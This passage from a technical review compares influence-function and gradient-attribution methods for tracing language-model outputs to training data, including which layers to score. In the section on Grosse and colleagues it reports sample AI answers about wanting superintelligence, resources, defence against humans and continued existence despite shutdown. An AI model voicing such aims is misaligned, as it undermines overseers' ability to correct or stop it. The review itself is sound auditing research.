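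Finally, removing one passage is a much smaller change than removing a block of data, so the linear extrapolation is over a shorter distance. The test also doesn't depend on the effects of many examples adding up.

An audit that removes thousands of examples and trains a new model for longer, with a different seed, would have none of these advantages, so EK-FAC's 0.664 is a poor guide to its performance in one.

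The results also don't consistently support the advice to get as close to exact unrolling as possible. SOURCE scored higher than EK-FAC on GPT-2 but well below it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where SOURCE took nearly eight hours and EK-FAC took seven and a half minutes. Liu and colleagues used one seed per model and the same 50 removed passages for every query, so small differences, such as the one between AdamW-influence and MAGIC, mean little. EK-FAC's correlation was lower on both larger models, but each model's tokenizer divided the text differently, so the training passages were not identical.

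Li and colleagues handled random variation differently in their 2,550 leave-one-out runs, averaging both the measured effects and the attribution scores over 50 seeds. Within each seed, the runs with and without a passage shared the same starting parameters and batches.

The resulting correlations were 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, with 95% intervals of about 0.01 either way. These intervals account for the choice of queries but not the choice of the 50 passages to remove, so they understate the uncertainty. The correlations are lower than most of those on GPT-2 in dattri-LLM, even though both tests removed 50 random passages one at a time. Li and colleagues used longer runs of 384 updates and three times the peak learning rate, and their target was the average over seeds. LoRIF and LoGRA also use compressed gradients. It isn't clear which of these factors matters most without a test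 that changes them one at a time.

### No benchmark tests the last layer alone

None of these language-model comparisons includes a gradient or influence score computed from the last layer alone. Bergson, dattri-LLM and LoRIF include none, and *MAGIC* compares its method only with TRAK and EK-FAC. Deng and colleagues' accuracy test covers only the two forms of unrolling. In Liu and colleagues' separate speed tests, the methods exclude the output head.

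The closest tested method to a last-layer gradient score is representation similarity, which Li and colleagues included in their LDS test. It compares the last layer's activations at the final token of each passage. Its near-zero score is not evidence that a last-layer gradient score would also fail, because activation similarity ignores the model's errors.

Filling this gap would take little extra compute, because researchers can reuse the retrained models to test any new method. Testing EK-FAC on all layers and then on the output head alone, against the same retrained models, would show directly how much accuracy the shortcut loses.

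The results for AdamW-influence show that a method can save memory without dropping layers. Using 5,120 randomly chosen weights from each layer, about 0.2% of the weights in GPT-2's largest feed-forward matrices, it still reached a correlation of 0.680. It scored all 64 queries in 10 seconds, compared with 19 minutes using every weight.

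## Noisy fine-tuning data: which layers find the bad examples

Researchers have compared the last layer with other layers in text classifiers, but not in models that generate text. Yeh and colleagues argued in 2022 that the last layer is a poor choice and that the first, the word embeddings, works better. Dmytro Vitel and Anshuman Chhabra tested larger models in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* and got their best results mostly from layers in between.

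### The cancellation effect

Yeh and colleagues noticed that some weights receive large gradients from almost every example, but in opposite directions, so the weights barely move during training. These weights explain little of what the model learned, yet they add large numbers to every TracIn score. To measure this, they defined a cancellation ratio for any group of weights:

cancellation ratio = total of (learning rate × gradient length) over all examples and checkpoints / total distance the weights moved between checkpoints

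Suppose three examples have gradients of 4, −3 and −0.9 for one weight. Their sizes add up to 7.9, but the gradients themselves add up to 0.1, so the ratio for a single step is 79. If the gradients were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, nothing would cancel and the ratio would be 1.

Yeh and colleagues tested individual layers of a small convolutional network that sorts news articles into four topics. They scored the training examples using one layer at a time, removed those with the highest or lowest scores for a query, retrained the network, and averaged the change in the probability of the query's correct topic. If a method works, removing helpful examples lowers this probability and removing harmful ones raises it.

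| Layer scored | Cancellation ratio | Average similarity of two examples' gradients | Change after removing "helpful" examples | Change after removing "harmful" examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | 0.035 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | 0.075 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.21 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | not given | −0.065 | +0.046 |

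The two later layers did badly, and removing the examples that the last layer marked as harmful even made the prediction worse. The embeddings did only about as well as all the layers together, so these results are weak evidence for preferring the embeddings to the whole network.

Yeh and colleagues' explanation is that examples share more of their processing in later layers, which makes their gradients more alike. That fits oddly with cancellation, because gradients that point the same way add up. For many gradients of equal length with an average cosine similarity of c, the cancellation ratio is roughly 1/√c, which is 5.3 for the first layer's similarity and 2.1 for the last layer's. These similarities don't contradict the measured ratios, because they come from test examples at one point in training. But they do suggest a simpler problem, which is that it's hard to tell examples apart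 in a layer where all the gradients look alike.

Other results in the same work support this simpler account. When BERT, an older kind of language model, was trained to classify toxic comments, the 100 training comments that last-layer TracIn ranked highest for a query included, on average, 49 of the 100 with the largest training errors but only 22 of the 100 with features most similar to the query's. One training comment was among the 20 most helpful or the 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 test comments. The ranking depended more on which comments the model fitted badly than on the query.

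### Scoring the word embeddings

The embedding layer is a table with one row of weights for each word in the vocabulary. A text produces gradients only for the rows of its own words, so the gradient product reduces to a sum over shared words:

TracIn-WE score = sum over words in both texts of (training text's gradient for the word · query's gradient for the word)

This makes the score quick to compute even though BERT-base has 23 million embedding weights. The score reflects more than which words two texts share, because each word's gradient passes back through all the layers above and depends on how the model used the word. Yeh and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that all contained "not". The gradients for that word had a similarity of 0.34 when both sentences used it to negate a liking for something, and −0.05 when one used it in "not only". Texts with no ordinary words in common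 still share the special markers that open and close every input.

For the main tests, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on toxic comments, news topics and MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 10 to 100 examples per query (20 to 5,000 for MNLI) and retrained ten times for each setting. They also tested replacing the feature similarity in the last-layer score with TF-IDF, a standard measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. Each cell shows two average changes in the correct class's probability, the first from removing helpful examples and the second from removing harmful ones.

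| Task and model | TracIn, last layer | Influence function, last layer | TF-IDF version | TracIn-WE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT-small | −0.013, +0.023 | −0.008, +0.014 | −0.067, +0.063 | −0.100, +0.149 |
| News, BERT-small | −0.021, +0.028 | −0.018, +0.033 | −0.090, +0.072 | −0.166, +0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT-base | +0.006, +0.026 | not tested | −0.004, +0.005 | −0.198, +0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | +0.001, +0.003 | −0.011, +0.023 | −0.001, +0.006 | −0.030, +0.033 |

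The MNLI figures for TracIn-WE come from a version that keeps only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text. On the three BERT models, the differences are large compared with the variation between runs, but this isn't true on RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, where the standard deviations are around 0.02.

Replacing the last layer's features with TF-IDF left the score's error terms unchanged, so its success on the first two tasks suggests that those features are the weak part. TF-IDF didn't help on MNLI, where a single negation can reverse the answer.

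Yeh and colleagues also tried to correct 40 borderline mistakes by the toxicity classifier. Removing the 50 most harmful comments according to TracIn-WE and retraining corrected a mistake 73% of the time. Using a last-layer influence function to choose the comments corrected 33%, hardly better than the 30% corrected by retraining with nothing removed.

These tests require a lot of compute (the one on MNLI took 19,800 fine-tuning runs), and for BERT they compared only the two ends of the network. Yeh and colleagues limited their claim about the last layer to classifiers in which the whole model is trained, and did not test generative tasks.

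### Flipped labels in four larger models

Vitel and Chhabra used a different test to study the layers in between. They reduced eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, to two classes each and flipped 20% of the training labels at random. Each run had up to 4,500 training examples, 500 validation examples and 500 test examples, and they repeated every setting with 10 seeds. The models were RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters), Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They trained only a classification head and LoRA adapters in the attention layers.

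They fine-tuned each model on the noisy data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They scored each training example by its average influence on the validation set, using TracIn at a single checkpoint, the cosine similarity of gradients, and DataInf, an approximate influence function. They then removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores and retrained from the original starting point. They did this separately for the embeddings, four equal groups of attention layers, and the classification head.

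Each win rate in the table is the share of comparisons, on the same dataset and seed, in which a group of layers led to higher test accuracy than another choice. The first number is for TracIn and the second for DataInf, which took too much compute to run on the embeddings.

| Layers scored | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.54, – | 0.44, – | 0.40, – | 0.50, – |
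| First quarter of attention layers | 0.50, 0.29 | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.42, 0.49 | 0.61, 0.53 |
| Second quarter | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.54, 0.58 | 0.57, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Third quarter | 0.44, 0.40 | 0.38, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.49 | 0.29, 0.39 |
| Last quarter | 0.36, 0.55 | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17, 0.36 | 0.17, 0.18 | 0.22, 0.16 | 0.20, 0.20 |

The head came last or tied for last in every column except DataInf on RoBERTa. In the three larger models, the first half of the network usually beat the second half. On RoBERTa, the best choice was either the embeddings or the last quarter, depending on the method. The table therefore supports a looser claim than Vitel and Chhabra's conclusion that middle attention layers are the most reliable.

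The embeddings stayed frozen in these runs, so retraining could not change them and an exact influence function would give them no weight. Where their gradients do work as a score, they must be summarising what happens in the layers above.

On Llama, using scores from any group of layers to choose which 30% of the examples to remove worked no better than removing 30% at random. Many examples with flipped labels received high scores, as if they helped. Vitel and Chhabra blame the model's shallowness (16 attention layers, compared with 24 to 32 in the others). They later beat random removal using a single adapter matrix in a middle layer, but they had picked that layer by checking which layers caught the most flipped labels. An auditor couldn't pick a layer this way because they wouldn't know which labels were wrong.

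### The case against cancellation

Vitel and Chhabra also measured cancellation in each group of layers. The embeddings had the lowest ratios, between 2.2 and 3.5. In Llama the classification head came next, at 3.1, compared with 4.0 to 8.4 for the attention layers, but it was the worst group for finding bad labels. The rank correlation between a group's cancellation ratio and the accuracy after filtering was weak, ranging from −0.4 to 0.3.

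The paper also proves that including weights with heavy cancellation can improve a score. Suppose a mislabelled example and a clean one have gradients of 1 and −0.5 for one weight, which gives a cancellation ratio of 3. For a second weight, their gradients are 2 and −1.99, which gives a ratio of 399. If the query's gradient is 1 for both weights, the two examples' scores differ by 1.5 using the first weight alone and by 5.49 using both. The second weight helps because the opposite gradients that cancel in training also distinguish the two examples.

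The proof shows only that such queries exist. If the query's gradient for the second weight were −0.5, adding that weight would shrink the gap to about 0.5. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that adding a weight can shrink or widen the gap.

Their measurements don't quite refute the original claim either. They computed the ratio at one checkpoint, because following it through training would have meant processing one example at a time. They also measured accuracy on a whole test set, whereas Yeh and colleagues removed examples separately for each query. But the measurements do show that a low ratio is not a safe way to choose layers for cleaning a dataset.

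### Averaging, ranking and voting

A score for cleaning a dataset has to combine each training example's influence on hundreds of validation examples, often across several layers. The usual method is to average. Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives, both of which ignore validation examples that the model misclassified. Ranking orders the training examples by score for each validation example and layer, then adds up the ranks. Voting assigns, for each validation example and layer, k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next lowest, and so on down to zero, where k is the number of examples to remove.

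Suppose we must remove one of three training reviews, A, B and C, and A is a positive review mislabelled as negative. Their scores are (−6, 1, −1) and (−5, −1, 1) for two positive validation reviews, and (14, −2, 3) for a negative one. The average scores are 1, −0.67 and 1, so removing the review with the lowest average removes B. If each validation review instead casts one vote against the training review with the lowest score, A gets two votes and B gets one, so A is removed.

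The next table shows Mistral's test accuracy averaged over the eight datasets. Random removal gave 73.6%. Removing all the flipped examples, plus enough clean ones to make up 30%, gave 81.9%.

| Layers scored | TracIn, averaging | TracIn, voting | DataInf, averaging | DataInf, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 74.2% | 77.6% | – | – |
| Layers 0–7 | 75.2% | 78.6% | 74.9% | 78.8% |
| Layers 8–15 | 73.3% | 78.2% | 75.7% | 78.3% |
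| Layers 16–23 | 70.8% | 77.7% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| Layers 24–31 | 70.2% | 77.7% | 69.7% | 77.5% |
| Classification head | 70.2% | 77.7% | 69.8% | 77.1% |
| All | 70.2% | 78.3% | 73.6% | 78.2% |

The classification head did worse than random removal when its scores were averaged, but came within two points of the best layers when they were combined by voting. The head's gradients must therefore have contained most of the information about which labels were wrong, and averaging obscured it. On this model, how the scores were combined mattered more than which layer they came from.

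Ignoring misclassified validation examples doesn't explain the gain. Ranking ignores them too, and it raised the TracIn result for the head only to 70.6%.

A likelier reason is that a mislabelled example pushes the model toward the wrong class on every input. This harms validation examples of one class and helps those of the other, and the effects partly cancel in an average. In a vote, helping some validation examples doesn't make up for harming others, so training examples with large errors collect votes whichever class they favour. If so, voting on the head comes close to ranking examples by how badly the model fits them. Voting helped much less with cosine similarity, which discards the length of each gradient and so the size of the error. Accuracy for the head rose from 65.9% to 68.8%, still below random removal.

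Voting did not always help. It lowered accuracy for cosine similarity in most of Mistral's layers. On Llama, it raised TracIn's result for the head from 68.9% to 71.7%, still below the 76.3% from random removal.

### From wrong labels to removal effects

Finding mislabelled examples, like finding exposed ones, is easier than tracing a prediction to the training examples that affected it. Vitel and Chhabra removed up to 1,350 examples at once and measured a single accuracy figure. A method could do well on this test by flagging every example with a high training loss, without identifying which example affected which prediction. They compared their scores with random removal and with perfect knowledge of the flipped labels, but not with a ranking by loss, so it isn't clear how much the gradients added. The removal tests by Yeh and colleagues are closer to attribution because each query had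 its own list of examples to remove.

A classification head is also a poor substitute for a language model's output head, mainly because the two heads have different kinds of error. With two classes, the error is a single positive or negative number, so examples with the same label have errors of the same sign, and their gradients differ only through their features and the size of the error. In a language model, the error has one entry per token in the vocabulary, and texts that continue with different words can have very different errors. The last-layer gradient may therefore distinguish training examples better in a language model than in a classifier. The heads also differ in size, though this matters less. With 4,096 features, a two-class head has about 8,200 weights, while the output head of a 7-billion-parameter language model can have 131 million.

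Vitel and Chhabra ran one check on generative tasks, with Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. Using three datasets of grammar and maths instructions, they tested whether training examples of the same type as the query received the highest scores. Early layers did poorly, and results usually dropped again in the last attention layers. The best layers were generally around 20 to 24, even though layers 16 to 31 of Mistral had been among the worst at finding flipped labels when scores were averaged. This suggests that the best layer depends on the task as well as the model, though the check involved no retraining.

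### A spread of layers

If no single layer is reliably best, one can instead use layers spread across the whole network. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this in an appendix to *Concept Influence*, which includes experiments on fine-tuning data that makes models broadly harmful. They compared EK-FAC influence scores computed from all the layers with scores from regularly spaced subsets. Even with only every fifth or sixth layer, the correlation with the all-layer scores stayed above 0.9 in almost all settings. The exceptions were the datasets of bad medical advice and faulty maths solutions, where it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. For their main results, they used every self-attention layer and left out the feed-forward layers, which needed much more memory and gave similar performance.

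In a model with 30 layers, taking every fifth layer gives six layers spread across all depths. Vitel and Chhabra found that influence scores fall into early, middle and late groups, with strong agreement within each group and weak agreement between them. A regular sample includes layers from all three groups, while the last layer represents only the late one, so results from sampling every fifth layer don't support using the last layer alone. The correlations from Kowal and colleagues also measure only how closely the sampled-layer scores match the full scores, not how well either predicts the results of retraining.

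## Models of up to 52 billion parameters: how influence is spread over layers

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on how layers differ in large models that generate text. It introduced EK-FAC influence functions and applied them to four pretrained language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters.

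### Which weights and which documents

Grosse and colleagues scored only the feed-forward weights in each transformer block and treated everything else as fixed, including attention, embeddings and the output head. They chose the feed-forward weights because these make up most of the model and because earlier work had traced factual knowledge to them. Their "upper layers" are feed-forward weights near the top of the stack, so their results are only indirect evidence about scores computed from the output head.

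Each query was a prompt with a completion. A passage's score estimates how much the log-probability of the completion would rise if the training data contained one more copy of that passage. A score of 1 means the probability would be multiplied by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 means it would rise by about 11%. Many of the completions came from an early version of Anthropic's AI assistant, a fine-tuned model larger than the four under study. The scores therefore concern how pretraining made such an answer possible, not why the assistant gave it.

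Computing a gradient for every pretraining passage would have taken too much compute. For most results, the team scored a random sample of at least 10 million passages, each 512 tokens long, rather than only the 10,000 passages that best matched the query in a keyword search, because a keyword search can miss passages that are related to the query in meaning but share few of its words. They computed each passage's gradient once for many queries together, and compressed each query gradient matrix to rank 32 so that all the query gradients fit in memory. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 16,384, this reduces 67 million numbers to about 655,000. The sample was a fraction of the corpus, so it probably missed some passages with even higher scores.

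When choosing which passages to display, the team also usually skipped those whose scores came almost entirely from a few tokens, because they often looked irrelevant. The cutoff corresponds to a passage in which about two tokens account for all the influence. It isn't known whether such passages reflect errors in the method or real effects. Skipping them makes the displayed results look more sensible than the raw rankings.

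### Validation without retraining

Nobody retrained any of these four models to check the scores. Grosse and colleagues instead compared EK-FAC with the PBRF, which describes a small adjustment around the finished parameters. On small regression and image networks, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on each of ten test examples. For the 810-million-parameter model, they used five queries and approximated the PBRF with many optimizer steps. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the much slower LiSSA algorithm did, and better than a plain gradient product.

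This supports EK-FAC as a way to calculate the PBRF, but agreement with the PBRF doesn't guarantee agreement with retraining. Grosse and colleagues say they do not address how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. The check also used total scores, so it did not test whether EK-FAC divides the total correctly among the layers.

A smaller comparison shows how much the curvature affects the ranking. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the team ranked 100,000 passages with the 810-million-parameter model. Relevant keywords appeared in 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages and in 10 of the gradient product's top 50. The gradient product ranked a text about damaged cars first.

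### An even average that hides large differences

Because EK-FAC ignores the curvature that links layers, its score is a sum of one term per layer. Grosse and colleagues took 50 random queries and the 500 highest-scoring passages for each, then divided the depth of the 52-billion-parameter model into nine equal parts. On average, each part contributed about equally to the influence.

They cite this as a reason not to rely on the last layer. An even average is weak evidence for that, though. If the influence of every passage were spread evenly over the layers, any one layer would produce the same ranking as the whole network. The shortcut goes wrong when passages differ in where their influence lies, as in this invented example:

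| Passage | Lower third | Middle third | Upper third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

Each third of the layers contributes 3 on average, and A, B and C have equal totals, but a score computed from the upper third alone puts C far ahead of A and B.

The method also makes average influence more likely to be even across layers. If one layer's gradients are ten times as large as another's, its curvature is about a hundred times as large. Its damping grows by the same factor, because the team set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. Dividing by the curvature then cancels the larger gradients of the query and the training passage. This helps explain how influence can be even across layers when Ran and colleagues found that gradient size peaks sharply at the output head.

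The differences between queries are more informative than the average. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts, such as what water is made of, and for famous quotations. Arithmetic problems, computer code and translation drew mostly on the middle layers. When the assistant played a dangerous AI, most of the influence was in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest layers.

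An upper-layer score therefore looks most defensible for facts and quotations. But an auditor also needs it least in these cases, because searching for the words would often find the source. For six famous passages, the top-ranked training texts always contained the exact wording.

### What an upper-layer score returns

In one query, a user asks the assistant about its goals, and it replies that it wants to become superintelligent, gather resources "to survive and thrive", and defend itself against threats from humans. Grosse and colleagues took the 10,000 passages with the highest total scores for this query and ranked them again using only a third of the layers at a time. They did the same for the inflation query. The table describes the top passage in each ranking.

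| Layers counted | Query about the assistant's goals | Query about measuring inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower third | Speculation about fake video, state surveillance and an AI that turns on its rulers | A report on the US Consumer Price Index for July 2018 |
| Middle third | An essay arguing that a machine with a goal would resist being switched off | A list of economic indicators that doesn't mention the Consumer Price Index |
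| Upper third | A management text about organizations that learn fast enough to survive and thrive | An explanation of consumer price indices in India |

The essay about machines that resist being switched off also ranked first when all the layers were included. Someone who had only the upper-layer ranking would have looked first at the management text, which shares a stock phrase with the answer. They might have concluded that the assistant was stringing together clichés, and missed the possibility that it had learned the role from writing about the dangers of AI.

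The upper layers did better on the inflation query because their top passage names the index that completes the sentence, while the middle layers' top passage only covers the same subject. Which layers are more useful depends on whether the auditor wants the source of a fact or of an attitude.

The comparison gives only the first passage in each ranking, so the essay may have been second or two-thousandth in the upper-layer list. The team also re-ranked only passages that had already scored well on all layers together, so an upper-layer search of the full sample could have produced a quite different list.

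Grosse and colleagues measured the change in ranking, but their description of the middle layers as more abstract is a judgement based on reading the passages. Neither shows which passages made the model more likely to give the answer. Testing that would require removing the top passages from each list and retraining the model.

No single passage has much influence. The essay's score was 0.088, so another copy of it would make the assistant's full answer only about 9% more likely. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

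### Model size, language and word order

In the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, many top passages shared only a phrase with the query. In one query, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it wanted to "continue existing". One of the top passages for it was about an Israeli coalition government with no right to continue existing. For a question about making paperclips, one top passage was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages for the shutdown query included a scene in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave its computer behind, and another in which a man expects to die in the desert.

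These contrasts rest on people's reading of the passages. Paid readers reviewed the top passages for seven queries and judged most of them relevant. This partly guards against bias from the researchers' own expectations, but a passage can be relevant without being influential.

The layer pattern was also less clear in the smallest model. Influence again came mainly from the upper layers for facts and quotations, and from the middle layers for translation. Arithmetic and code showed no clear pattern, and the team suspects this is because the model was poor at them.

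To test influence across languages, the team took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and for a query about water, then measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of both queries. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size. The test covered only two queries and did not divide the scores by layer, so it doesn't show that the middle layers represent information shared across languages.

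Word order had a surprisingly large effect on influence. For a query about the first president of a fictional republic, a made-up training sentence had high influence if it described the office before giving the name. If the name came first, the influence was about the same as for the name alone. Swapping English sentences and their Mandarin translations in one training passage cut its influence on a translation query from 0.116 to 0.030. A passage with only the Mandarin scored 0.020.

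To explain this, Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model may process words it has already read mainly in its lower layers and work out the next word mainly in its upper layers. Training on a sentence with the name first would then change different weights from the ones that later produce the name. If so, an upper-layer score would mainly reflect the words of the completion, which fits the phrase-matching in the table. The explanation is untested, and real training might transfer knowledge between the two word orders in ways that influence functions can't detect.

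### Reasoning in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the same approach to ask whether models look up answers or apply a method. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They too used only the feed-forward weights to compute the scores, and they acknowledge this as a limitation because some reasoning may take place in attention.

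For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, this fell to 7.4% and zero. Yet the data did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, which a search found in documents outside the top 500.

Documents that demonstrate the method ranked highly. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others.

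*Under the Influence* (2026) objects that such evaluations do not explicitly verify that high-scoring documents have the property that matters. A document might score highly because it shares with the query some other feature that tends to accompany that property. Ruis and colleagues partly anticipated this by writing control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but gave the answer in the prompt. These mostly did not show the same correlations. But they also found that the way a model lays out its steps accounted for some of the correlation between real questions.

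Ruis and colleagues also ran removal tests on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned each model, removed the examples with the highest influence on 50 test questions, and then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining examples five times for each setting. The table shows the results for the largest removal in each test. Higher perplexity or lower accuracy means the removed examples mattered more.

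| Test | Examples removed | Random removal | Gradient product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, perplexity | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, reading comprehension accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, multiple-choice accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

EK-FAC did best in all three, and the tests on the larger model measured whether its answers were correct, not just how probable they were. But on that model EK-FAC beat the gradient product by about five percentage points, which is similar to the variation between runs. The tests also used at most 10,000 examples, so they support rankings of pretraining documents only indirectly.

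### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

Chang and colleagues showed why finding the answer in a top-ranked document can mislead a reader into trusting the ranking. They searched their 8-billion-parameter model's entire training set for the sources of about 5,400 facts. Another language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. To test for influence, they used the tail-patch, which measures how one extra training step on the passage changes the probability of the correct answer.

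| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko, a text-similarity model | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| Gradient product | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 |

Keyword search was much better at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the prediction more than twice as much. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90. Even if the tail-patch somewhat favours gradient methods, the results are a good reason not to judge an influence method by whether its top documents contain the answer.

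Many of TrackStar's top passages seemed to support a guess. For example, when the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, who campaigned on Ethiopian human rights. That passage could teach the model to associate the name with Ethiopia. Other top passages looked like plain errors, such as a podcast announcement for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit. TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer. Similarly, the top passages for Grosse and colleagues' larger models were closer in meaning to the query.

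The gradient product failed mainly because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients. Scaling every gradient to length one, with no other change, raised its success rate from 1.5% to 39.3%. The number of candidates also matters. On a test of how high the right sentence ranks, where 1 is perfect, TRAK scored 0.401 with about 300 candidates but 0.001 with 19.6 million. A last-layer score that does well on a small benchmark could therefore fail on a full corpus.

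### No direct repeat of the layer analysis

No later study appears to repeat Grosse and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis on large pretrained models. TrackStar gives equal space in its compressed gradients to eight groups of layers, from the bottom of the network to the top, but Chang and colleagues did not compare the groups. These gradients cover only attention and feed-forward weights, so none of the three large studies of pretraining data tested the output head, the layer for which last-layer scores are easiest to compute.

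More recent work partly supports these findings. *Steering by Influence* uses the same split by layer to choose examples for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. It weights the examples differently at each layer because an example can be highly influential at one layer and negligible at another. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* also favours middle layers, but mainly for finding mislabelled examples in classification data.

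Ran and colleagues offer some evidence in favour of the last layers. In two families of language models, the similarity between pairs of examples varied least in the middle layers and more near the end. That could make examples easier to tell apart in the last layers, regardless of how much the middle layers contribute to meaning. Fine-tuning also barely changed how gradient size was distributed over the layers, so the output head's large share is not limited to pretrained models. Neither result shows whether the differences between examples in the last layers predict the effects of retraining.

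## Pretraining corpora with one property removed

Researchers can check an influence ranking by pretraining a small language model twice, which would be too expensive with a 52-billion-parameter model. In *Under the Influence*, Johannes Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus minus the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. When only the first model gets a test item right, it probably learned the answer from the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

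### What the filtered models lost

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with up to 356 million parameters on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. Each grammar test pairs a correct sentence with a slightly different incorrect one, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The table shows results for the largest corpus. Polarity items have 100 test pairs, and each of the other constructions has 1,000.

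| Construction | Example pair (correct / incorrect) | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Pairs only the full model got right | Pairs only the filtered model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Wh-islands (question word order) | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
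| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |

The attribution test used only the pairs that the full model alone got right. Some of these pairs were probably included by chance, because each model was trained with a single seed and the two models saw their data in different orders. The 103 reflexive pairs that only the filtered model got right give an idea of how much the results vary for reasons other than the filtering.

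Chance could be a bigger problem for facts. The experiment used a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens and tested 3,221 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The two names in each fact appear together in at least ten sentences. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in all three phrasings. For each fact the full model knew, every sentence containing both names was removed. Sentences with only one of the names were also removed, unless that name was very common.

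The filtering lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%, and by 3.7 points in the same test on the openly licensed corpus. On Wikipedia, only the full model knew 261 of the facts, and only the filtered model knew another 158. If chance flips equally many answers in each direction, it could explain more than half of the 261. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest another reason for the filtered model's gains: removing "Warsaw" eliminates a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Repeating the training with several seeds would help separate the two explanations.

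### The contrast score

To cancel the effect of irrelevant similarities, such as a shared mention of boys or injuries, Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence:

contrast score = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence

Suppose "The boy hurt his knee" scores 0.30 for the sentence with "himself" and 0.28 for the one with "herself", while "The king blamed himself" scores 0.20 and 0.05. The knee sentence ranks first if we use only the score for the correct sentence, with "himself", but the king sentence ranks first, by 0.15 to 0.02, if we subtract the score for the incorrect one.

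They ranked 5 million sampled sentences for each construction. The table shows what share of the ten sentences with the highest contrast scores contained the construction, using the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Construction | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
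| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, the best result was 35% on the openly licensed corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best there, with K-FAC close behind and gradient similarity last.

BM25, the keyword search, scored 100% on reflexives, matched the best method on wh-islands and did worse everywhere else. Its perfect score was almost guaranteed, because Sindlinger and colleagues had identified reflexive sentences by searching for reflexive pronouns, and "himself" is the only word that distinguishes the correct sentence from the incorrect one. On facts, the contrast hurts BM25, because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the match on "France", so any sentence about France scores well.

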